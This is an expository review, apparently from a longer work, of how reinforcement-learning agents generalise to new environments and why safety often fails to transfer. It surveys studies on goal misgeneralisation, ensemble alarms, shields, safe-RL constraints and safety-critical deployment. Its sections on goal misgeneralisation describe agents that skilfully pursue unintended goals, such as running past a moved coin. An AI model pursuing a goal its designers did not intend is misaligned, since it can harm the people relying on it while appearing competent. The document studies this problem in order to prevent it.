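Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, a 30% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a dress. An agent loses one point for each wrong guess, and an episode stops after 20 guesses. An agent that keeps answering "shirt" loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. An agent that works by elimination, trying "shirt", then "coat", then "dress", loses only 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. Both agents score perfectly on pictures they have learned, so training does not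 favour elimination. Ghosh and colleagues compared the standard agent with one that used elimination and one that guessed at random after its first mistake. All three did equally well in training, but the standard agent did worst on new pictures.

An agent with no memory can't remember which answers it has ruled out. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best policy is to guess at random, choosing each answer with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is correct. In the example, it would guess "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%, and would lose about 1.7 points on average. So an agent that has to generalise may do best by acting at random or by using a memory, even where a perfectly informed agent would need neither.

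The same reasoning applies to environments in general. A limited set of training environments is consistent with many possibilities about how the rest behave. From the agent's point of view, a new episode is like one in which someone has picked one of these possibilities at random and not said which. The return that a policy π can expect in testing is

E[J_M(π) | D],

where D is the training data, M is one of the possibilities, and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return if M is true. The average weights each possibility by its probability given D. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that it concerns knowledge and POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that can't see the full state.

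The guessing agent can see the information it needs, unlike the grid agent that sees only its own square. An agent trained on more pictures would be better at extracting that information.

Training can also favour a policy that does worse in new environments. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice it reads the training zoos' maps perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it fails four times as often as it would have by looking. In each zoo, going straight to the right enclosure beats looking through windows. Looking is better only because the robot can't be sure which enclosure is right, and by the end of training it has no such doubt about the training zoos.

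The effect can be severe. A PPO agent trained on only 50 levels of Procgen's Maze game got worse at new mazes as training went on, and finished below the random policy it had started with. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different random samples of the levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which can still choose any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP avoided the decline in Maze. With the usual 200 training levels, it did better than PPO on new levels in three of the four games they tried and equally well in the fourth. Four policies only roughly represent all the possibilities that fit the training data, so this experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the generalisation gap it accounts for.

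### More varied training, chosen to suit the agent

The most direct remedy is to train in more environments, so that less is left uncertain. Software makes this easier by generating levels automatically. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported that generated levels could overcome overfitting to a fixed set in simple arcade games, but that agents could then overfit to the kind of level the generator produced. Their performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator was used in training.

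The order of training matters as well as the variety. In many Procgen games, agents trained on more levels eventually scored higher even on the training levels themselves, which is unusual in machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the natural mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum because skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones. Designers can also choose a curriculum deliberately.

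*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which DeepMind trained agents on a large number of tasks. Software generates both the landscape and the goals. A goal combines simple relations between objects, players and floors, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, and the agent receives a description of its own goal. Most generated tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the system tests each one ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task for training only if the agent seldom scores highly, the agent usually does better than the random policy, and the random policy does badly. The thresholds for these conditions change during training.

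After training on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This is a low standard, since an agent earns reward on every step in which its goal holds, and it needs only one such step in an episode of 900. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than ideal for any one task. For example, it might try things out until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state. They also report that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed, so choosing training tasks to suit the agent seems to have been essential.

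### Memory that lets a policy adapt

An agent cannot know some facts about a new environment in advance, however varied its training. DeepMind's next version of XLand added hidden rules. For instance, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, they vanish and a purple cube appears. An agent can discover such a rule only by experimenting, and it has to remember the result. If Ghosh and colleagues are right, an agent should deal with uncertainty left over from training in the same way.

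*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, the agent DeepMind built for these tasks. During training, AdA attempted the same task up to six times in a row. The world was reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could earn more reward by using early attempts to learn the rules and later ones to exploit them. During testing, its parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory, which covers roughly the last 1,800 steps.

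DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. Its score improved with more attempts on over 80% of them, and it kept improving when allowed 13 attempts, more than it was ever given in training. On its first attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at generalising without practice.

The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice at similar rates. AdA sometimes scored higher, but the people reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

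The team varied the agent's design and training to see what mattered. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses its whole past into a single summary, could not adapt in these tasks, but networks with attention, which can look up individual past moments, could. Choosing training tasks near the limit of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random, and the most effective method kept an archive of tasks on which the agent's estimated regret was high. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for the larger network and on the tasks where agents did worst. RL² had used the same basic idea in 2018 with two episodes and a small recurrent network, so its poor results were probably due more to the scale and the type of memory than to the idea.

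AdA relied on restarting the task to improve. Its reported score counts only the last attempt, so earlier mistakes do not lower it. In one test task, combining the wrong pair of objects makes them disappear, which can leave the agent unable to finish the task until the world resets. An agent that discovers rules this way would need some other means of avoiding mistakes in settings where they are permanent.

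### Unfamiliar games without instructions

A large pretrained model has learned from enormous quantities of text and other data before it acts, so it starts with far broader experience than any game generator can provide. Puzzles with fixed questions and answers show little about how well such a model explores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of games to test this. It follows the view of Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, that intelligence is efficient learning.

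Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can use a few keys or select a square, and nothing on the screen moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. The foundation published 25 games as examples and kept 110 private. The private games' rules overlap little with those of the public games.

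Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen it before. The foundation's claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and an individual might fail several.

The score depends on efficiency. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model gets about (h/a)² of the credit for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a model that completed every level right at that limit would score only 4%.

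In March 2026 the leading models all scored below 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. The low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. A harness that researchers had developed using three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation took this as evidence that the models could read the screens and operate the controls, but that a strategy people had built for some games didn't necessarily work on others.

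Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of the private games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's features for managing long tasks, which in Astra's case preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. The gap was wider when Astra used little reasoning effort, with scores of 17.5% under the standard harness and 98.0% under the Provider Adapter. As with AdA, how well the agent adapted depended greatly on what it could remember.

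Astra also learned quickly. In a run with the Provider Adapter that scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The humans were members of the public who had completed the level, not expert players. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. This measure of efficiency counts only actions in the game, not computation, which was expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game, while the people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

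Astra's notes bear on whether capable agents use world models. As it played, Astra devised a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules that seemed to govern them and the steps still to carry out. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, extended it to predict the movements of patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. An analyst can read this kind of model directly instead of inferring it from the agent's choices, because the agent has written it down and plans with it.

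ARC Prize tested finished models and did not compare ways of training them, so these results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. They also don't show how closely a model's training resembled the test. Keeping the games private prevents developers from training on those exact games, but they could still generate and train on millions of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. During one test, Gemini 3 correctly used the code that assigns a number to each colour in those puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

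ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, and their rules and goals are closed-ended and deterministic, unlike much of the real world. In a deterministic game, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, so one try can show what it does. A perfect score therefore gives no evidence about how an agent would handle a brake that fails once in a thousand journeys.

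## Why safety can fail to carry over when competence does

An agent can reach its goal in most new environments and still do serious harm in the rest. It can also skilfully pursue a goal its designers never intended. A success rate doesn't reveal either problem.

### Three kinds of failure

In new layouts of the small grid, an agent may be incompetent and wander until its moves run out. It may be competent but dangerous, reaching the goal in 90% of them and walking into the lava in the other 10%. Or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent that has learned to go to the right-hand end of the middle row might avoid the lava and arrive there in every layout, wherever the goal is.

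Making an agent more skilled fixes failures caused by incompetence. It makes a dangerous agent safer only if the added skill includes recognising the danger, and it makes an agent with the wrong goal better at achieving that goal.

Regret doesn't distinguish between these failures, because it measures only the shortfall from the best possible policy. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and any performance below it is detrimental. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

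Suppose a tidy house is worth 100 with no robot, 150 with the best possible robot, and 0 with its contents scattered at random. A robot that raises the value to 120 has a regret of 30 but does some good. One that knocks over a vase and leaves the house worth 99 is detrimental but not catastrophic. One that leaves it worth 10 has destroyed 90% of the value the tidy house had over a random jumble. Marklund and colleagues set zero at a random jumble rather than the worst imaginable outcome because they are concerned with agents that cause harm as a by-product, not agents that seek it.

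### Lava in unseen grids

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of whether agents avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar place. Each environment was a five-by-five grid with walls, one lava square and one goal. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and an episode ended at either square or after 50 steps. The rules were the same in every grid, so the agent could learn all it needed to know about lava in training. In new grids, the researchers regarded running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one.

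In one experiment, agents were trained by deep Q-learning for a million episodes on sets of up to 1,000 grids. Even after training on 1,000 grids, the standard agent walked into lava in some unseen grids. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava rather than running out of time.

In one version of the task the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it saw only the squares around it and uncovered the rest by moving. Seeing the whole map helped agents solve more of the new grids, but they entered the lava about as often as agents with the partial view.

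Two simple changes reduced the number of catastrophes, even with few training grids. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The agent averaged their estimates of each move's value. Suppose the lava is to the left, and eight networks correctly value moving left at −0.8, but one wrongly values it at 0.9. If all nine value "up" at 0.3, the mistaken network alone would go left. The average for "left" is about −0.6, so the ensemble goes up.

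The other change was a blocker, a separate network that learned from the training records to predict whether a move would end in the lava. If the blocker rated the agent's preferred move too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and the episode ended if no move passed. With more than 100 training grids, agents that used the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe moves.

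### Dangers several steps away

The same researchers then tried CoinRun, simplified so that lava was the only hazard. They trained five agents on each of four training sets, which contained 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combined each group of five by majority vote or averaging. Neither method did significantly better than a single agent at reaching the coin or avoiding the lava. There was at most a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

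Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal move takes the agent straight into the lava. In CoinRun, the agent may land in lava about five steps after it jumps, and it cannot change course in mid-air, so it has to recognise the danger before jumping. A blocker that detects only the last action before a disaster would also act too late.

OATML, the Oxford research group behind the experiment, suspects another cause. When several agents decide each step jointly, successive actions may not belong to the same plan. One agent might favour a run-up and a long jump while another favours a pause and a short jump, and a mixture of the two could leave the jump too short. Grid agents don't have this problem because they have no momentum.

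The ensemble was still useful as an alarm. Each of the five agents had a value network that estimated its future return. The researchers combined the average of the five estimates, μ, with their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much they disagree:

U = αμ + βσ

They adjusted the weights α and β and used the value of U to decide when to raise an alarm. With 10 training levels, the average and the disagreement together predicted a fall on the next step better than the average alone. This is probably because separately trained networks learn similar values for familiar situations but extrapolate differently to unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement can reveal that a situation is unfamiliar even if their average is wrong.

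Disagreement helped less when the alarm had to give warning of a fall ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. An alarm one step before a fall comes after the agent has jumped, when it can do nothing to save itself. Such an alarm would prevent harm only if a person or another system could intervene in a way the agent cannot.

### Constraints that hold for one patient

Kenton and colleagues' agents knew about danger only through the reward. Safe reinforcement learning algorithms treat it separately. They maximise expected return while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the cost, below a limit:

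maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Both expectations refer to the training environment, so meeting the limit there does not imply that the agent will meet it in a different one. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how much this matters using simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin and meals, but it cannot observe how sensitive a patient is to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs it.

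The researchers trained policies with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, using one patient from each age group and type of diabetes, and tested them on patients not used in training. Seven of the algorithms kept the training patients' blood glucose in the recommended range 83% to 89% of the time, but only 74% to 78% of the time for new patients, below the 80% the researchers required. The eighth algorithm performed badly on both groups, at 37% for training patients and 39% for new ones, so it had no generalisation gap.

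In this test, keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement. The results therefore show that an agent that meets a safety constraint in training may not meet it elsewhere, but they don't show that an agent stayed competent while becoming unsafe. Training also used only one patient per group, which provides very little variety.

Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a shield, a program that predicts a patient's glucose after each of the agent's likeliest actions and discourages those that would take it out of range. To allow for prediction errors, the shield uses a lower limit of 80 milligrams per decilitre instead of the clinical limit of 70. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised time in range by about 14 percentage points with two of the algorithms. For those without pumps, time in range rose by less than one point with two other algorithms,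 and glucose became more variable. The shield can also fail if its predictions don't account for something, such as an unreported meal.

### The coin that moved

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels until they reliably reached the coin, then put it in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They had kept their skill but used it to pursue an unintended goal.

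A raw success rate can hide this. In a later replication, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept moving to the right, past the coin, rather than seeking it out. Its small advantage may just reflect its ability to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. In training, the coin stands next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or simply to go right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The agent's critic, the network that estimates values during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave its highest values to positions just before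 the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

Agents in other games also learned substitute goals. One trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another was trained in levels with few keys and rewarded for opening chests with them. In levels with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

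Showing that an agent pursues a wrong goal, rather than just performing badly, requires a test of whether it pursues a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it is trying to reach some goal and one in which it follows an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

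### Why training reward cannot separate the goals

Let V_coin(π, θ) be the return of policy π in level θ if the reward is for touching the coin, and V_end(π, θ) its return if the reward is for reaching the end. In every training level the coin is at the end, so

V_coin(π, θ) = V_end(π, θ)

for every policy. The learning algorithm receives only observations, actions and rewards, and these are the same whichever goal the designers had in mind. It therefore makes the same changes to the network in both cases. The reward function isn't mistaken, since it pays for the coin and nothing else. It simply never has occasion to penalise an agent that ignores the coin.

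More levels of the same kind can't teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than go right, because both goals fit those levels equally well. The agent in the 2023 replication trained on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network needed to nearly close its generalisation gap. The goal an agent learns depends instead on which features the network and training algorithm pick up most easily. Going right is probably easier to learn than recognising a small coin.

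Varying the coin's position during training does help agents learn to pursue the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each level. The agent coped with coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the first 80% during training.

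Without such variety, it is hard to say which outcome would be correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

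Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice more systematically. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, trained some of them on a second object, and then tested each agent 100 times on every pairing of 24 objects. Nothing in training required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but the agents mostly had them. In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

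The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After training on a second goal, agents continued to value features of the first, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Brown and Young built a simple model of this process and fitted it to agents trained on one object. It predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects better than the alternatives they tried.

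Such predictions could warn a designer about a wrong goal before deployment, but the evidence is still narrow. All 298 agents in the study used one type of network and one algorithm in one kind of maze. Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the object of the right colour. Which features most influence an agent seems to depend on details of the set-up.

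### Training on the levels with the most regret

If a few informative levels can correct a goal, a training method could look for them automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed one such method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their main example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going there usually works.

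If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages at most 0.01 below the best policy. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it may stop at this policy. In a deployment where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse could earn a return of 0.

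Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on those:

minimise over π the maximum over θ of [V(best policy, θ) − V(π, θ)]

The adversary would respond to the corner-seeking mouse by choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the mouse's regret is close to 1. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and so in any mixture of levels it might meet later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for any wrong goal, even one not known in advance.

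In their experiments, mice trained in the ordinary way on random levels learned to seek the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese's position, ordinary training worked when the dish and cheese were apart in just 1% of levels. Regret-based methods also succeeded in the corner maze when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version, which could modify levels and calculate regret exactly, remained robust in all three games tested, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one.

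Exact regret is seldom available because calculating it requires knowing how well the best policy would do. The more practical versions instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. In a game with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the informative levels, so the estimates were misleading and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When no training level distinguished between the goals, the adversary could help only if it could create levels that did.

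The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. Designers are perhaps most likely to have overlooked those cases.

Another approach lets the agent learn from the new levels. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* kept training on levels where the coin had been moved, with no reward information from them, and learned to go for the coin. But it had to encounter the changed conditions before it could adapt, so this isn't zero-shot generalisation.

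### Why a safe controller may be harder to learn

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that these failures stem partly from safety itself, not only from poor training methods. They consider agents that receive a task description and must learn a mapping from tasks to ways of acting, called controllers. In their account, the mapping to safe controllers can change much more sharply from task to task than the mapping to controllers that are merely effective.

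The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a mapping f can change. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. A small constant means that similar tasks always need similar controllers.

For example, suppose a drone must fly to a target on a line ten metres ahead, x metres to the right of centre (negative x means left). A pillar two metres wide stands in the centre, halfway there. A drone that ignores the pillar flies straight and is x/2 metres to the right of centre at the halfway point. The mapping from target position to halfway position then has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5. A safe drone has to pass at least one metre from the centre. It goes round the right side for a target 0.1 metres to the right, and round the left side for one 0.1 metres to the left. These targets are 0.2 metres apart, but the paths are at least two metres apart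 at the pillar, a ratio of at least 10. The ratio grows without limit as the targets get closer to the centre.

Now suppose a learner has seen only the targets at −1 and 1, has learned both tasks perfectly, and draws a straight line between the two answers. For the effective drone, the answers are −0.5 and 0.5, so the learner predicts 0.25 for a target at 0.5, which is right. For the safe drone, the answers are −1 and 1, so the learner predicts 0.5 and the drone flies into the pillar.

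Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the agent's action and a disturbance:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

The task is a matrix that specifies how much each deviation of the state costs. The effective controller minimises the expected cost, and the safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbance of limited total size. Under certain conditions, the Lipschitz constants satisfy

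L_safe ≥ [a³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × L_effective.

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly one state carries over to the next, ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when actions are penalised less. The number a, between 0 and 1, describes how well these matrices line up. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and a = 0.9, the factor in brackets is about 4.9 when ‖A‖ = 0.05, so the safe mapping is at least about 4.9 times as sharp. When ‖A‖ = 0.3, the factor is 0.81, which doesn't establish that the safe mapping is sharper. In simulations, however, the safe mapping's estimated constant was consistently larger, even where the proof's conditions failed.

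The factor can be arbitrarily large, but only as ‖A‖ approaches zero. Systems with ‖A‖ near zero settle almost by themselves, so the effective controller hardly needs to change between tasks. The largest ratios are therefore due as much to the effective mapping being easy as to the safe one being hard.

### Copying safe and unsafe teachers

The same study tested the idea on more realistic agents. In each experiment, a student network learned to imitate either a teacher that only performed the task or one that also acted safely. In one experiment, the student flew a simulated quadcopter to 30 training targets and then had to reach 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another allowed for disturbing forces of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight.

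The other student was a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, that operated software for managing customer records. It learned 24 types of task from GPT-5.2 and was tested on six more. The safe teacher followed extra rules, such as warning the user before saving personal information or entering an implausible email address.

| Student | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
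| Quadcopter | Effective only | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Resists disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language model | Effective only | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

For the language model, the error is the percentage of actions that differ from the teacher's. For the quadcopter, it is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. On new targets, the student's actions were therefore off by about 5% with the effective teacher and by 12% and 14% with the safe ones.

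The students copied safe and unsafe teachers almost equally well on training tasks, so the large differences in error on new tasks support the theory. But these errors measure departures from a teacher, not collisions or broken rules. A language model that gave the right warning in different words would count as wrong. The students also had to infer some safety requirements from examples, because the language model never saw its teacher's rules and the quadcopter's input didn't include the positions of the cubes. Supplying that information might reduce the difference.

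The theory covers only linear systems and only resistance to disturbances, not the avoidance of forbidden states. It also relies on earlier research to connect a large Lipschitz constant with poor generalisation. In the experiments, the students learned by imitation, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning can discover a danger by running into it, so it might generalise differently. The results from Kwon and colleagues' patients provide some evidence that safety also transfers poorly after reinforcement learning, but no evidence that the cause is the same.

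### Whether better generalisation brings safety

One could argue, with good reason, that all this calls for better generalisation, not for a separate concern with safety. In CoinRun, a character that dies doesn't reach the coin, so an agent that completes more levels can die in fewer. Cobbe and colleagues' agents completed far more new levels when they had trained on more levels. The remedies for a wrong goal also worked by adding variety to training, which is the standard way to improve generalisation.

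The argument is weaker when an agent can succeed and cause harm in the same episode, or when harm is too rare to affect the average, as with the robot that always took the short route despite a small risk of collision. Kenton and colleagues' agents also solved more grids when they could see the whole map, but they did not enter the lava noticeably less often.

Greater skill may make an agent with the wrong goal more harmful. Langosco and colleagues argue that such an agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. This comparison understates the danger of incompetence, since an accident with a car or an insulin pump can kill. Their experiments show that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that the results are catastrophic, since their agents only missed a coin or some cheese. The concern is more convincing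 for agents with wide powers, which could do much more damage before anyone stopped them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think greater capability could also help with safety, because a more capable system would make a better adversary, able to find or construct the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. Whether this benefit keeps pace with the danger depends on whether developers use the extra capability for this purpose.

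The kind of variety in training seems to matter most. Tens of thousands of extra levels made the agents more skilled at CoinRun without teaching them to pursue the coin, while moving the coin in 2% of levels changed their goal. Slutzky and colleagues' results suggest that, even when training includes the right kind of variety, agents may need more of it to behave safely than to behave effectively. If so, an agent's success on new tasks will often make it seem ready for use before it has learned to do them safely.

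## Why safety-critical use raises the demand for guarantees

If an agent fails on new levels of a game, its developers lose some time and retrain it, but the first failure of an agent that drives a car or controls an insulin pump may kill someone. The argument for requiring stronger guarantees before releasing such an agent has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In a safety-critical setting, failures are severe or irreversible, so developers can't let a released agent learn by failing.
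2. Deployment brings conditions that were absent from training.
3. A good average doesn't keep rare failures down to an acceptable number.
4. An agent that acts fast or unattended leaves people little time to correct it.
5. Therefore, developers need evidence about the agent's behaviour in unseen environments before they release it.

### How far the premises hold

An agent in a safety-critical setting usually can't be allowed to learn by failing, but it can make some mistakes if a second controller keeps it safe. *Real-DRL* (Mao, 2025) describes an agent that keeps learning on a real machine while a controller designed from the machine's physics steps in when needed and gives the agent examples to learn from. Mao tested the method on a four-legged robot. This approach still requires evidence that the second controller works in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

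Deployment differs from training more in some uses than in others. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, observe that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where an agent could practise at length, in the target environment or an accurate simulator, and where the environment changed little. Their example is an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Systems that deal with people usually lack both advantages. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient's daily life, experiments may do harm, and habits and technology can change within a few years.

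The premise about averages mostly concerns scale. An agent that fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-episode test without failing, but over a million episodes it would fail 100 times on average. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten trips a day, completes a million trips in ten days.

An average can also hide where the failures are. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields so that atomic nuclei can fuse. The agent had to raise the current in the plasma and then pull the plasma off the inner wall into a shape held by the magnetic field alone. It formed this shape in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and held it to the end in 58%. It held the shape to the end in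 about 73% of scenarios with a target current below 300 kiloamperes, but in only 28% of those with a higher target. Adishchev and colleagues suspect that some of the high-current targets are impossible without extra heating. They intend the agent for planning experiments in a simulator, where a failure wastes only computing time, but the same failure rate would be a serious problem on a real machine.

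How much time people have to step in also varies. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 56 metres if a passenger needs two seconds to look up and take the wheel. A doctor reviewing a recommended dose has much longer, so the argument for guarantees is weaker, provided that the doctor really checks. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

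The conclusion requires evidence, and a guarantee is only one form of it. Ordinary tests may be enough when failures do little harm or happen often enough to show up in testing. As failures become rarer and more serious, a good test score is less informative about them and a guarantee is more useful, provided that its assumptions hold where the agent will work.

### Trials in fusion, flight and driving

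Fusion researchers have gone furthest in using deep reinforcement learning to control a difficult physical process. Adishchev and colleagues list five tokamaks on which such agents have controlled the magnetic field. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several agents on one of these, DIII-D in San Diego.

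DIII-D's standard control system estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The agents skip the estimate and use the magnetic sensor readings and coil currents directly to send commands to 18 coils 4,000 times a second. In the quarter of a second a person might take to react, an agent would send a thousand commands. The agents learned in a simulator that varied the plasma's temperature and the starting coil currents and added noise to the sensor readings.

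The engineers limited what each agent had to handle. The standard system started every discharge, and the agent took over near the end. These discharges mainly served other experiments. A separate fast controller could keep stabilising the plasma's vertical position. Each agent worked with only one arrangement of the coil wiring, which engineers sometimes change between discharges.

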